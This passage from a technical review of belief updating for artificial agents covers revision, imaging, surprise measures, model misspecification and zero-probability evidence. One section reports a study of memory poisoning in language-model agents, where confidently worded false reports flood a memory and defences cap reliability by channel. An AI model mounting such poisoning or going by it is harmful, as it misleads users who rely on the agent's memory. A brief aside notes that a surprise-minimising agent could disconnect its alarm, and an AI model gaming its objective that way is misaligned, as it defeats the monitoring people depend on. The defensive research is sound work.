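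Jeffrey's wider position, radical probabilism, is that experience and thought may change credences directly, without making any proposition certain. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, has defended it for artificial agents, partly because processing is noisy at every stage, so there may be no clear point at which a signal counts as observed. To treat an internal signal as certain, an agent would also have to model everything that could have corrupted it, and a realistic agent is much smaller than the world it would have to model. Radical probabilism also lets a teacher give an agent feedback about an abstract question, such as whether a line of reasoning is sound, without first describing that feedback as a sensory event. The feedback can be virtual evidence, which gives each hypothesis a likelihood that need not come from any proposition in the agent's model.

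The agent's credences should still be coherent at each moment, as far as it can manage. They should also equal their expected values after an update by any process the agent trusts (the martingale property), though this does not apply to changes caused by a bug or a cosmic ray. Otherwise, a bookmaker who knows the agent's present credences but not its future ones could exploit it.

The martingale property is quite restrictive even without conditionalisation. It alone implies Augenblick and Rabin's result that expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the agent's total expected movement can't exceed its initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Each swing of 0.2 adds 0.2 squared, or 0.04, to the total, so an agent that satisfies the property can expect to make at most about six such swings in its whole life, however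 long it thinks.

The main objection to radical probabilism is that it still permits too much. Schwarz points out that a chemist who dips litmus paper into a solution isn't free to respond to the colour in any way that keeps their credences coherent. Jeffrey agreed that there are norms for how to respond, but his rule doesn't supply them. The formula follows from the probability axioms alone, given the new credences in the partition and the unchanged conditional credences. Demski likewise grants that the axioms don't determine which processes an agent should trust.

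For sensors, this objection seems decisive in practice. Somebody has to write the code that turns a camera signal into evidence, and a sensor model makes the assumptions in that code explicit and testable. An agent's own reasoning is harder to model. The best-developed proposal is logical induction, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. No polynomial-time betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. This guarantee concerns the long run, so a designer who needs good credences by a deadline still has to check how often the agent's 70% judgements turn out to be right.

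### Revising a belief and tracking a change

Information can also be out of date. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguish revision, which corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which adjusts beliefs because the world has changed. For example, a record of Joe's salary needs an update when he gets a 5% raise, but a revision when the old figure turns out to be a typing error.

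Confusing belief revision with belief update can produce absurd explanations. Rens (2015), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, retells an example in which an agent believes that a beaker contains acid. The agent dips litmus paper into it, and the paper turns blue, indicating a base. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update, the agent has to suppose that something extraordinary happened, such as somebody switching the contents, when the sensible conclusion is that the beaker never contained acid.

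Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, show that revision and update are both forms of conditioning, applied to different initial assumptions. Revision assumes that propositions keep their truth values, while update allows them to change and prefers explanations in which anything abnormal happened as late as possible. They add that revision needs static propositions, not a static world. For example, the truth of "the block is on the table at time 0" doesn't change when somebody moves the block.

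An agent with dated propositions and a model of change can therefore revise and update its beliefs in one calculation. When the monitoring agent hears an alarm after a silent check, its credence in a present fault is 0.052, made up of 0.018 for a fault that was already there during the silent check and 0.034 for a new one. The agent has revised its view of the past, raising its credence in the older fault from 0.0011 to 0.018, and has also concluded that a recent change is the likelier explanation. Rens instead proposes mixing the results of separate revision and update procedures using a trade-off factor. That may help when the agent has no good model of change, but somebody has to choose the factor.

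### Imaging

Sometimes an agent wants to know what its credences should be if somebody *made* a proposition true. Imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1976, answers this question differently from conditionalisation. *About Updating* (2013) explains that imaging transfers the probability of each excluded world to the closest world that remains. In Lewis's words, quoted in *Imaginary Kinematics* (2018), "probability is moved around, but not created or destroyed".

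Suppose the proposition is that the alarm sounds, and a world counts as closest if it differs only in the alarm.

| | Before | After conditionalisation | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 0.0090 | 0.154 | 0.010 |
| Not faulty, alarm | 0.0495 | 0.846 | 0.990 |
| Faulty, silence | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 |
| Not faulty, silence | 0.9405 | 0 | 0 |

Conditionalisation discards the two worlds where the alarm is silent and scales up the others, so the credence in a fault rises to 0.154. Imaging moves the 0.0010 from "faulty, silence" to "faulty, alarm", and the 0.9405 from "not faulty, silence" to "not faulty, alarm", so the credence in a fault stays at 0.01. This is correct if a technician has pressed the test button, which sounds the alarm whether or not the machine is faulty.

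Most criticism of imaging is about how closeness between worlds is judged. If "faulty, alarm" were judged the closest world to "not faulty, silence", because alarms normally need faults, imaging would raise the credence in a fault to 0.95. Gärdenfors generalised the method by letting an excluded world share its probability among several others. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (Flaminio, Godo and Rosella, 2025) places conditionalisation in the same wider family, as the case where every excluded world divides its probability among all the remaining worlds in proportion to their existing probabilities. For an agent that acts, a measured model of its actions' effects is a better basis for these transfers than an intuition about which worlds are similar.

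### Reports that may be false

Logic-based systems often store beliefs as a set of accepted sentences, without probabilities. The leading theory of how to revise such sets is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Its success postulate requires an agent to believe a sentence after revising by it. Boutilier and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable if the observation may be wrong. An agent that receives conflicting reports would have to believe the last one, even if twice as many reports contradicted it as supported it.

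One approach distinguishes observing a proposition from the proposition being true, and conditions on the observation. It replaces probabilities with ranks, which are whole numbers that are higher for less plausible possibilities. In one example, a marketing agent thinks that somebody earns $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. It expects respondents to exaggerate, either by $20,000 every time or by $10,000 on the first survey and $10,000 more on each later one. The agent can therefore learn from a reported salary without believing it. When the respondent reports $60,000 on the first survey, the agent concludes that the salary is $40,000 or $50,000. When the respondent reports $70,000 on the second, it settles on $50,000.

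Repetition doesn't always make a report more credible. Suppose people who earn $100,000 usually leave a survey question about salary blank, while some who earn $90,000 round up. Each report of $100,000 is then further evidence for $90,000, even though people on either salary are more likely to report the true figure than the other one. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if a report is more plausible in every situation where it is true than in any where it is false, an agent that repeatedly receives it will come to believe it, unless the agent's evidence rules it out. This result assumes that each report depends only on the facts, not on earlier reports. To recover the success postulate, they have to assume that false observations are impossible.

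### Belief-based memory in language-model agents

Language-model agents face the same problem when they keep notes between conversations, because users change jobs, misremember things and contradict themselves. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory system called Nous. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as a user's employer, Nous stores a probability distribution over the possible values and updates it by Bayes' rule. If no new evidence arrives, the probabilities drift towards being equal, which is a crude way to allow for changes in the world. The tests never triggered this feature, so they don't show whether it works.

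The Bayesian update made no useful difference on ordinary questions. Singh used 385 questions from three conversations in LoCoMo, a benchmark of long-term conversational memory, and replaced the update with a rule that keeps the newest value. Accuracy as judged by a language model rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, while a stricter word-overlap score fell from 36.8 to 36.3. Most of the questions concern facts that are stated only once or whose latest value is correct. Nous also assigned every statement the same reliability, so it had little basis for preferring one source to another.

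Singh then had a language model rate the reliability of each statement from its wording, so that "confirmed" scored high and "I think" scored low. The test consisted of 60 invented scenarios in five groups. The task in each scenario was to give the current value of something after a series of statements, some of them false. In four groups, confident statements tended to be true. In the fifth, the speaker hedged the truth and asserted the falsehood confidently.

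| Method | Accuracy, four ordinary groups | Accuracy, misleading confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian update with rated reliability | 100% | 0% |
| Keep the newest value | 67% | 42% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 46% | 50% |
| Language model reads every statement | 90% | 17% |

Weighting sources by reliability therefore helps when statements conflict and the reliability ratings are accurate, but does harm when the ratings are inaccurate. Singh built the link between confidence and truth into the four ordinary groups, so the perfect score shows that the mechanism works, but not how often real speakers' confidence is a reliable guide to the truth.

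An attacker can also fake confidence. False statements in an authoritative style received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh's defence caps each statement's reliability at the trustworthiness of its channel, so confident wording on a scraped web page can't raise it above that limit. In simulations with four trusted reports of the truth and fifty false reports through a channel rated 0.2, the attack never succeeded against this defence, but it always succeeded against memories that kept the newest value, took a majority vote or based reliability on the wording.

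The cap works partly because Nous treats a low-rated report as evidence against its own claim, which is questionable. Nous gives a report with reliability r a probability of r if it is true, and spreads the remaining 1 − r over the alternatives. With two possible values and r = 0.2, a report is four times as probable if it is false, so the fifty false reports strengthen the agent's belief in the truth. This fits Singh's finding that the defence works at channel ratings up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. It also helps to explain why accuracy on the conflicting-statement tests fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came through a channel rated 0.3.

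An agent that has little trust in a report should usually treat it as carrying little information, rather than as evidence against what it claims. A better model would include the hypothesis that somebody has taken over the channel. Suppose the agent gives this a credence of 0.8 and assumes that an attacker would send the same claim every time, whether or not it is true, while an honest channel would always be right. Fifty identical reports then have a probability of 1 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, which multiplies the odds by only 1.25. One report would have the same effect, so an attacker gains nothing by sending more. A true correction would still slightly raise the agent's credence in it, but the agent would need to confirm it through another channel before relying on it.

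That other channel has to be independent. Singh found that the attack always succeeded when the false claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's rating. Keeping the original source's low rating attached to the claim brought the success rate back to zero in the simulation. However, Singh has not built the tracking system a real agent would need to do this.

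## Measuring surprise and deciding when the model is wrong

Every update rule discussed so far relies on the agent's model, meaning its hypotheses and their likelihoods. If the model is wrong, an agent can follow the rule perfectly and still become confident of something false. Surprising observations are a warning that the model may be wrong, but researchers use "surprise" for several quantities, which can have very different values for the same observation.

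### Four kinds of surprise

In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) sort 18 definitions into four classes. One class measures how badly the agent predicted the observation, and another measures how strongly the observation indicates that the world has changed. A third takes account of how confident the agent was, and a fourth measures how much the agent learned. The table gives one measure from each class, with its value when the monitoring agent hears its first alarm.

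| Measure | Formula | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | −log₂ P(E) | 4.10 bits |
| Bayes-factor surprise | P(E) by the initial prior / P(E) by the current belief | 1 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | KL(current belief ‖ posterior from a flat prior) | 4.13 bits |
| Bayesian surprise | KL(posterior ‖ prior) | 0.415 bits |

KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the hypotheses, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. For the alarm, Bayesian surprise is

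0.154 × log₂(0.154 / 0.01) + 0.846 × log₂(0.846 / 0.99) ≈ 0.607 − 0.192 = 0.415

The order matters. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, which gives 0.185 bits.

Surprisal depends only on the predictive probability, so the agent can calculate it from its state before the observation. Bayes-factor surprise also depends on the agent's initial prior. It equals 1 for the first alarm because the agent's current belief is still that prior. Bayesian surprise compares the agent's beliefs before and after the observation, so the agent can calculate it only after updating.

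Surprisal equals Bayesian surprise plus the average of −log₂ P(E | H) over the posterior, which for the alarm is 0.415 + 3.68 = 4.10 bits. The 3.68 bits come almost entirely from the possibility that the machine is sound and the alarm false. When observations are discrete, the average can't be negative, so Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal. An agent can therefore learn a lot only from an observation it thought improbable.

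Most of the surprisal in a typical check is noise. The agent expects 0.321 bits of surprisal, averaged over alarm and silence. An agent that already knew the machine's condition would still expect 0.288 bits, because it couldn't predict the false alarms. The difference of 0.033 bits is the expected Bayesian surprise, which is the average amount the agent learns about the machine from a check.

### Why high surprisal proves little

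Each sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and so a surprisal of 100 bits. This is far more than the alarm's 4.1 bits, yet anyone who flips a fair coin 100 times is certain to produce one with this surprisal. Comparing the surprisal with its expected value doesn't help either, because the expected value is also 100 bits.

If a coin is fair, a hundred heads in a row has the same surprisal as any jumbled sequence of the same length. It is suspicious because another hypothesis, that the coin has two heads, gives it a probability of 1. Even an agent whose prior credence in a two-headed coin was one in a million would be almost certain of it after seeing the sequence. No comparable hypothesis that the agent had thought of beforehand predicts a particular jumbled sequence. An observation counts against a model only if it is improbable in some respect the agent chose in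 advance, or much more probable under an alternative.

A fixed limit on surprisal is therefore a poor test of a model. If the monitoring agent questioned its model whenever surprisal exceeded 4 bits, it would do so at every alarm. With one check a day, this would happen about 21 times a year even if the model were exactly right.

### Becoming certain of a false model

An agent can also be badly wrong without much surprise. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.7, and gives each a credence of 1/2. The coin is in fact fair. After 200 flips with 100 heads, the odds in favour of 0.4 are

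(0.4¹⁰⁰ × 0.6¹⁰⁰) / (0.7¹⁰⁰ × 0.3¹⁰⁰) = (0.24 / 0.21)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 630,000 to 1

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but it is almost certain of a falsehood. The posterior compares the hypotheses only with one another, so a high posterior can mean only that the alternatives are worse. A model is called misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true.

Berk proved a general result about such models in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). In the modern form given by Jin in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For the fair coin, this divergence is 0.029 bits per flip for a bias of 0.4 and 0.126 for a bias of 0.7. The difference of 0.096 bits adds up to about 19.3 bits over 200 flips, which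 corresponds to the earlier odds of 630,000 to 1. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) to models that no finite list of parameters can describe, under conditions on the prior and the size of the model.

Berk also showed that the posterior may not settle if several hypotheses fit equally well. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 heads is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. If the flips continue, tails will eventually take the lead and the agent will become just as certain of 0.4. A learned agent that swings between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in another may have this problem.

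An agent that chooses its own actions can avoid surprise and still be wrong. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), the outcome depends on the agent's action x as a + bx, where a and b are unknown. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2, but the agent believes a is 2 and b is 1. As long as it keeps choosing x = 1, it predicts an outcome of 3 and gets 3. At x = 5 it would predict 7 and get 11, but it has no reason to try. Economists call a stable combination of this kind a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is best given the belief, and the belief fits the data from that action as well as the model allows. Jin reports Yaw Nyarko's 1991 finding that an agent with a misspecified model may never settle into an equilibrium and instead cycle forever, because the data from each action make another action look better.

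A long run without surprises is weak evidence for a model if the agent kept doing the same thing. Testing the model requires varying the agent's actions.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check tests whether the model produces data like the real data. The agent simulates many datasets from its model and calculates a summary of each, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips. It then finds the proportion of simulated datasets whose summary is at least as extreme as that of the real data. This proportion is a p-value, and a very small one suggests that the model is wrong.

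A prior predictive check, which George Box proposed in 1980, uses data simulated from the model before it has been fitted to any data. In the coin example, about half the simulated datasets would have around 80 heads and the rest around 140. The real count of 100 falls between these groups, so the p-value for "at least 100 heads" is about 0.5 and the model passes. A better summary would have revealed the problem, because hardly any simulated datasets have close to 100 heads.

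A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the model after the agent has updated on the observed data. The agent is now sure that the bias is 0.4. At that bias, the chance of at least 100 heads in 200 flips is only about 0.003, so the check reveals an error that was not visible in the posterior odds.

Posterior checks also have a weakness because they use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Suppose the agent had started by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely. Its posterior would then settle around the proportion of heads it had seen, so the simulated head counts would match the real one and the model would pass, even if the flips had been 100 heads followed by 100 tails. Counting the switches between heads and tails would reveal the problem, since the model predicts about 100 switches and the data contain one.

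*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) demonstrates this weakness on a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. When the prior allowed very large coefficients, the model overfitted but still passed the posterior check. It failed the paper's alternative, a holdout check, which fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest.

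An agent that runs a check repeatedly will get false alarms. A p-value is calibrated if it is uniformly distributed when the model is right, so that a 5% threshold rejects a correct model 5% of the time. An agent that runs such a check every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Posterior p-values are generally uncalibrated. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, note that they tend to cluster near 1/2, which makes false alarms rarer but missed errors more common. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, correct the distribution by also running the whole check on simulated datasets. However, Moran and colleagues describe a case where posterior checks corrected this way still fail to reject a wrong model with unlimited data, while the holdout check is certain to reject it.

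Holding data back makes detection slower. If the agent learns from the first 100 flips and tests on the second 100, with 50 heads in each half, the p-value is about 0.03 instead of 0.003. For an agent that observes things one at a time, Tesso and Vehtari's review offers the more natural method of testing each prediction on the next observation before learning from it. The agent then never tests a prediction on data used to make it, and it still learns from every observation.

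An agent can also compare its model with a specific rival. After each flip, it divides the probability the rival gives to the whole sequence so far by the probability its own model gives. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that if the agent's own model is right, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose the model has a bias of 0.4 and the rival is a fair coin. If the coin is fair, the ratio takes about 340 flips to reach 1,000. A threshold of 20 would take only about 150 flips, but the bound on the chance of a false alarm would rise to 1 in 20.

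These checks can run without human supervision. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses them to find and repair faulty statistical programs written by language models, because a program can run and return numbers even when its model is unsound. But a failed check doesn't supply a better model, so the agent still needs a replacement prior or a larger set of hypotheses.

### Detecting a change

A model may have been right and become wrong because the world changed. If the agent gives each possible change a probability in advance, it can handle this within Bayes' rule, and Bayes-factor surprise determines how much of its old belief to keep. Modirshanechi and colleagues assume that a change replaces the old state of the world with a new one drawn from the initial prior. The exact Bayesian update is then a mixture:

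new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief updated on E + γ × initial prior updated on E

where γ = mS / (1 + mS). S is the Bayes-factor surprise, and m is the prior probability of a change divided by the probability of no change. The weight γ is the agent's credence that a change has just happened.

Suppose an agent is learning how often an alarm sounds and starts with every rate equally likely. The first 98 checks are silent, and the agent knows that the rate stayed the same throughout them. If the rate still hasn't changed, the agent puts the chance of an alarm on the next check at 0.01. Before each later check, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new rate replaces the old one. If an alarm sounds on the next check, S is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and γ is about 0.05. After a second alarm in a row, the agent's credence that the rate has changed is 0.63, and after a third it is 0.98.

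The agent therefore needs two or three alarms to notice a change. It would react faster if it thought changes were more common, but isolated alarms would then mislead it more. With a 1 in 100 chance of a change before each check, γ after the first alarm is 0.34, and the agent expects an alarm at the next check with probability 0.24 if nothing changes in between. That probability is much too high if the first alarm was a fluke and the alarm rate is still about 1 in 100. No setting avoids both errors, so a designer has to decide which is worse.

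### Slower updating with tempered posteriors

If a designer suspects that the likelihoods are wrong but doesn't know how, one precaution is to make the agent learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. In the coin example, η = 0.1 reduces the odds for a bias of 0.4 from 630,000 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. The agent is less overconfident, but it still favours the same false hypothesis and will become certain of it after enough flips. Tempering delays that certainty, which leaves more time to discover the error by other means.

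Tempering works best when the agent is counting the same evidence several times. With the stuck alarm, for example, three alarms carry only as much information as one. With η = 1/3, the agent's credence in a fault after three alarms is 0.154, which is correct, whereas ordinary updating gives 0.98. But after the first alarm the credence is only 0.026, when it should already be 0.154. If the alarms are independent, the agent needs three times as many as it would with ordinary updating to reach the same confidence.

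Peter Grünwald's "safe" Bayesian method chooses η from the data. It tries several values and keeps the one whose posteriors best predict each observation from the earlier ones. This takes more computation, and it needs enough data to distinguish the values. Tempering also departs from conditionalisation, so an agent that plans to temper is open to the Lewis–Teller Dutch book if it bets according to its stated likelihoods. A designer who knows why the evidence is redundant should model the redundancy in the likelihoods instead.

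### Agents that minimise or seek surprise

Some designers make surprise part of an agent's objective, and the choice of measure then strongly affects the agent's behaviour. An agent that minimises surprisal will prefer predictable surroundings. This can be useful where disorder is the main danger, and researchers have used it to train agents to keep a game of Tetris under control. But the monitoring agent could reduce its expected surprisal from 0.321 bits to zero by disconnecting the alarm.

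Agents that seek surprise explore more, so researchers have used prediction error as a reward. In a well-known failure, the "noisy television", an agent stays in front of a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one. A monitoring agent that sought surprisal would likewise prefer a broken alarm that sounded at random half the time, which gives 1 bit of surprisal per check but no information about the machine. An agent that seeks Bayesian surprise avoids this problem if it already knows that the alarm is random, because the noise then changes none of its beliefs.

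Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an attempt to get both kinds of behaviour from one principle. For a present observation, the agent picks the belief Q that minimises the variational free energy:

F = KL(Q ‖ prior) − average over Q of log P(E | H)

If the monitoring agent hears the alarm and keeps its credence in a fault at 0.01, F is 4.28 bits. If it moves its credence to 0.154, F falls to 4.10 bits, which is the surprisal of the alarm and the lowest value F can take. Minimising free energy is therefore a way to calculate or approximate the Bayesian posterior, and this part of the theory is uncontroversial.

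### The dispute over expected free energy

To choose a plan, an active inference agent minimises a different quantity, the expected free energy. With exact inference, this has two parts:

G = −(expected log probability of the observations under the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain)

The agent's preferences are a probability distribution in which desired observations are likely. The information gain is the expected Bayesian surprise, so an agent that minimises G seeks both desired outcomes and information. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) gives the usual justification, which is that a system that minimises free energy can consistently believe only that it will go on doing so, and should therefore expect to follow plans with low expected free energy.

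Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that G isn't what one gets by extending F into the future. The formula for F contains the agent's belief *after* the observation. Keeping that belief, and averaging over possible future observations, gives what they call the free energy of the future. The expected free energy instead contains the belief the agent holds *before* the observation. The difference between the two is exactly the information gain:

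expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

On this account, the agent's curiosity comes from the change of formula, not from the principle. Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it up includes information gain as a penalty. Whether it discourages exploration depends on how one specifies the preferences. With exact inference and the same preferences over observations as in G, the penalty cancels out and only the first part of G remains, so the agent is indifferent to information for its own sake. Either way, minimising free energy doesn't explain why the agent should seek information.

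Later work mostly supports the objection. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, looked for a single definition that would yield the four versions of expected free energy in the literature. One candidate yields all four, but it has no known justification and restricts which preferences an agent can have, while another has a justification but yields only two. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, derive expected free energy, together with a cost for changing beliefs, by minimising a variational free energy. But to do this they add "epistemic priors", terms that favour informative plans, so the designer still builds in the preference for information.

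Nuijten and colleagues tested these terms in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that showed which arm it was. In 200 runs, agents with the extra terms always visited the cue and found the reward. Two versions without them never visited the cue, and found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs. This shows that the terms work, but an agent that planned for how it would respond to the cue would also visit it, just to get the reward. In a second maze, where movement was partly random, a standard expected-free-energy planner visited the cue in only 66% of runs, because it compared fixed sequences of actions and so couldn't plan to react to what it saw.

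The best defence of expected free energy may be that it approximates this kind of foresight. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that it approximates the Bayes-optimal policy by adding a bonus for information. The approximation can still mislead an agent, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. For example, the monitoring agent would still get its 0.033-bit bonus for checking the alarm on a machine about to be scrapped.

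## Revising beliefs after an observation that had been ruled out

Suppose the monitoring agent's designer is sure that a newly installed machine can't be faulty, and that a machine without a fault never sets off the alarm. The agent then gives an alarm from a new machine a probability of 0. If the alarm goes off anyway, to apply Bayes' rule the agent must divide its credence in "fault and alarm", which is 0, by the predictive probability of an alarm, which is also 0. Conditionalisation is undefined here because any number multiplied by 0 gives 0, so the division has no single answer. A program that applies the rule literally will crash or return an error value. The surprisal of the alarm is infinite, which is a sign that the model is wrong but doesn't show what should replace it.

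A less obvious failure occurs if the designer rules out faults but allows for false alarms. The calculation then works, but a prior of 0 multiplied by any likelihood is 0, so the agent will have no credence in a fault even after a thousand alarms.

In both cases, the agent can represent the possibility that a new machine is faulty but gives it zero credence. Possibilities missing from the model need different methods.

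### Giving everything some probability

The simplest remedy is never to give a credence of 0 to anything that is logically possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

The rule guarantees an answer, but the answer depends on tiny probabilities that the designer has probably never measured. Suppose a new machine is faulty with probability one in a million, and a working one sets off the alarm with the same probability. After an alarm, the agent's credence in a fault is 0.47. If false alarms are a thousand times rarer, that credence is 0.999, and if faults are a thousand times rarer instead, it is 0.0009. Agents with these three sets of probabilities would all have been almost certain that the alarm would stay silent, and would have behaved identically until it sounded.

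Giving every possibility the same small minimum probability doesn't solve this, and it may not be feasible in a large model. A machine with 40 components, each either working or broken, has about 1.1 trillion possible states. If each state had a probability of at least one in a billion, the total would be at least about 1,100, but probabilities must add up to 1.

Boutilier (1993), in *The Probability of a Possibility*, describes another drawback. If new evidence can overturn any belief, the agent can be certain only of logical truths, and it loses the use of simple rules of inference. A rule lets the agent draw a conclusion from a few facts and ignore the rest of what it knows, whereas a probabilistic inference has to take account of all the relevant evidence. It may take less work to accept a conclusion and revise it on the rare occasions when it is wrong. On this view, an event with probability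 0 is one the agent doesn't treat as a serious possibility, though it may still happen.

No agent can follow Cromwell's rule for continuous quantities. At most ten exact temperatures can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. All the temperatures with positive probability could therefore be put in a list. No list, even an infinite one, can contain every exact temperature in an interval, so almost all of them must have probability 0.

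The usual way to update on an observation that had probability zero is to condition on a narrow band around the observed value and let the band shrink, but the answer can depend on the band's shape. Suppose two independent sensors each report a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent learns that the two numbers are exactly equal. If it conditions on their difference being close to 0, the expected shared value should be 1/2. If it conditions on their ratio being close to 1, the expected value should be 2/3, because a given percentage gap is wider for larger numbers, which gives them more weight. Kolmogorov's theory, which Rescorla used to extend the Dutch book theorem, resolves this ambiguity by making the conditional probability depend on all the observations the agent might have made, as well as the actual one.

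Real sensors round their readings, so a designer can usually avoid conditioning on an event with probability zero by using "the display showed 21.4 degrees", which has positive probability. But software can also produce unintended zeros, because standard double-precision arithmetic turns positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴ into 0. If readings follow a normal distribution, one that is 40 standard deviations from the average gets a likelihood of exactly 0, and so does a series of 250 observations with a likelihood of 0.05 each. Storing the logarithms of probabilities prevents this.

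### Storing fallback beliefs

A designer can instead decide in advance what the agent should believe if its prior fails. The formal version is a conditional probability system. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi had the idea in 1955, and the economist Roger Myerson introduced it to game theory in 1986, because players need beliefs about one another even after a move that nobody expected. The system gives every hypothesis a probability on every possible piece of evidence, including evidence with probability 0. The agent must be certain of whatever evidence it has. The probabilities must also fit together, so that if G entails F and F entails E, then

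P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E)

If F has positive probability given E, the equation is Bayes' rule. If F has probability 0 given E, both sides are 0, so the equation doesn't constrain what the agent should believe after learning F.

Writing down a separate distribution for every possible piece of evidence would be impractical. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) proves that an ordered list of priors is enough. The agent takes the first prior that gives the evidence positive probability and conditionalises it on that evidence. If the list covers every state, this always produces a conditional probability system, and with finitely many states every such system can be produced this way. Catonini and Lanzani require the same kind of list for an agent to avoid expected losses.

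Suppose a machine has stopped and the agent can think of six causes. The probabilities below come from Dominiak and colleagues' example of a coin that might land on its edge.

| | Fuse | Motor | Bearing | Shaft | Cut cable | Altered software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second prior | 0 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Third prior | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

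An engineer reports that the fuse and motor are fine. The first prior gave this a probability of 0, so the agent moves to the second and becomes 7/8 confident that the bearing has failed. If the engineer then finds that the bearing is fine too, the agent becomes certain that the shaft has failed. It won't consider sabotage until someone has ruled out the shaft as well.

A designer can build the list by asking what the agent should believe if everything it now considers possible turned out to be false, writing down the answer, and repeating the question until no possibilities remain. This takes more thought than setting a minimum probability, but an engineer can answer the questions.

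A lexicographic probability system, which Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel introduced in 1991, uses a similar list of priors, but the agent consults the later ones before anything surprising has happened, whenever the earlier ones leave its options tied. Suppose two repair kits cost the same and are equally good for fuses and motors, but one also contains a spare bearing. An agent that uses Ordered Surprises is indifferent between them, while a lexicographic agent takes the kit with the bearing. But the lexicographic agent would not pay even a penny extra for the bearing, no matter how much a bearing failure would cost. Breaking ties this way is a sensible precaution, but an agent that should pay for protection against bearing failure needs to give that failure a positive probability.

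### Choosing the nearest belief

*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes a rule under which the agent adopts the probability distribution nearest to its prior among those that assign the evidence probability 1. The designer can choose any measure of distance, as long as every other distribution is farther from the prior than the prior is from itself.

If the evidence had positive probability, choosing the new belief with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior gives the same result as conditionalisation, as does minimising several other measures. If the evidence had probability 0, this divergence is infinite for every candidate belief, so the designer has to extend the measure. One extension adds a fixed penalty for each step down a list of priors, which gives the same results as Ordered Surprises.

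Other measures give very different results. Straight-line distance divides the lost probability equally among the remaining possibilities. When the monitoring agent hears an alarm, it has to remove 0.9415 from silence, so it adds 0.471 to each of the two remaining possibilities. Its credence in a fault rises to 0.48, about three times the 0.154 that Bayes' rule gives. For the stopped machine, this measure gives each of the four remaining causes a credence of 1/4 once the fuse and motor are ruled out.

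The principle that agents should change their beliefs as little as possible rules out very little until one specifies how to measure the change. Dominiak and colleagues prove that, among agents that maximise expected utility and believe their evidence, the principle alone excludes only circular responses. A response is circular if learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A, yet its beliefs after learning A would differ from its beliefs after learning C.

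### The Hypothesis Testing model

An agent may also want to reconsider its prior after an observation it thought very unlikely but hadn't ruled out. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, gives the example of an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis very improbable. When the crisis comes, the investor may doubt the model instead of just updating within it.

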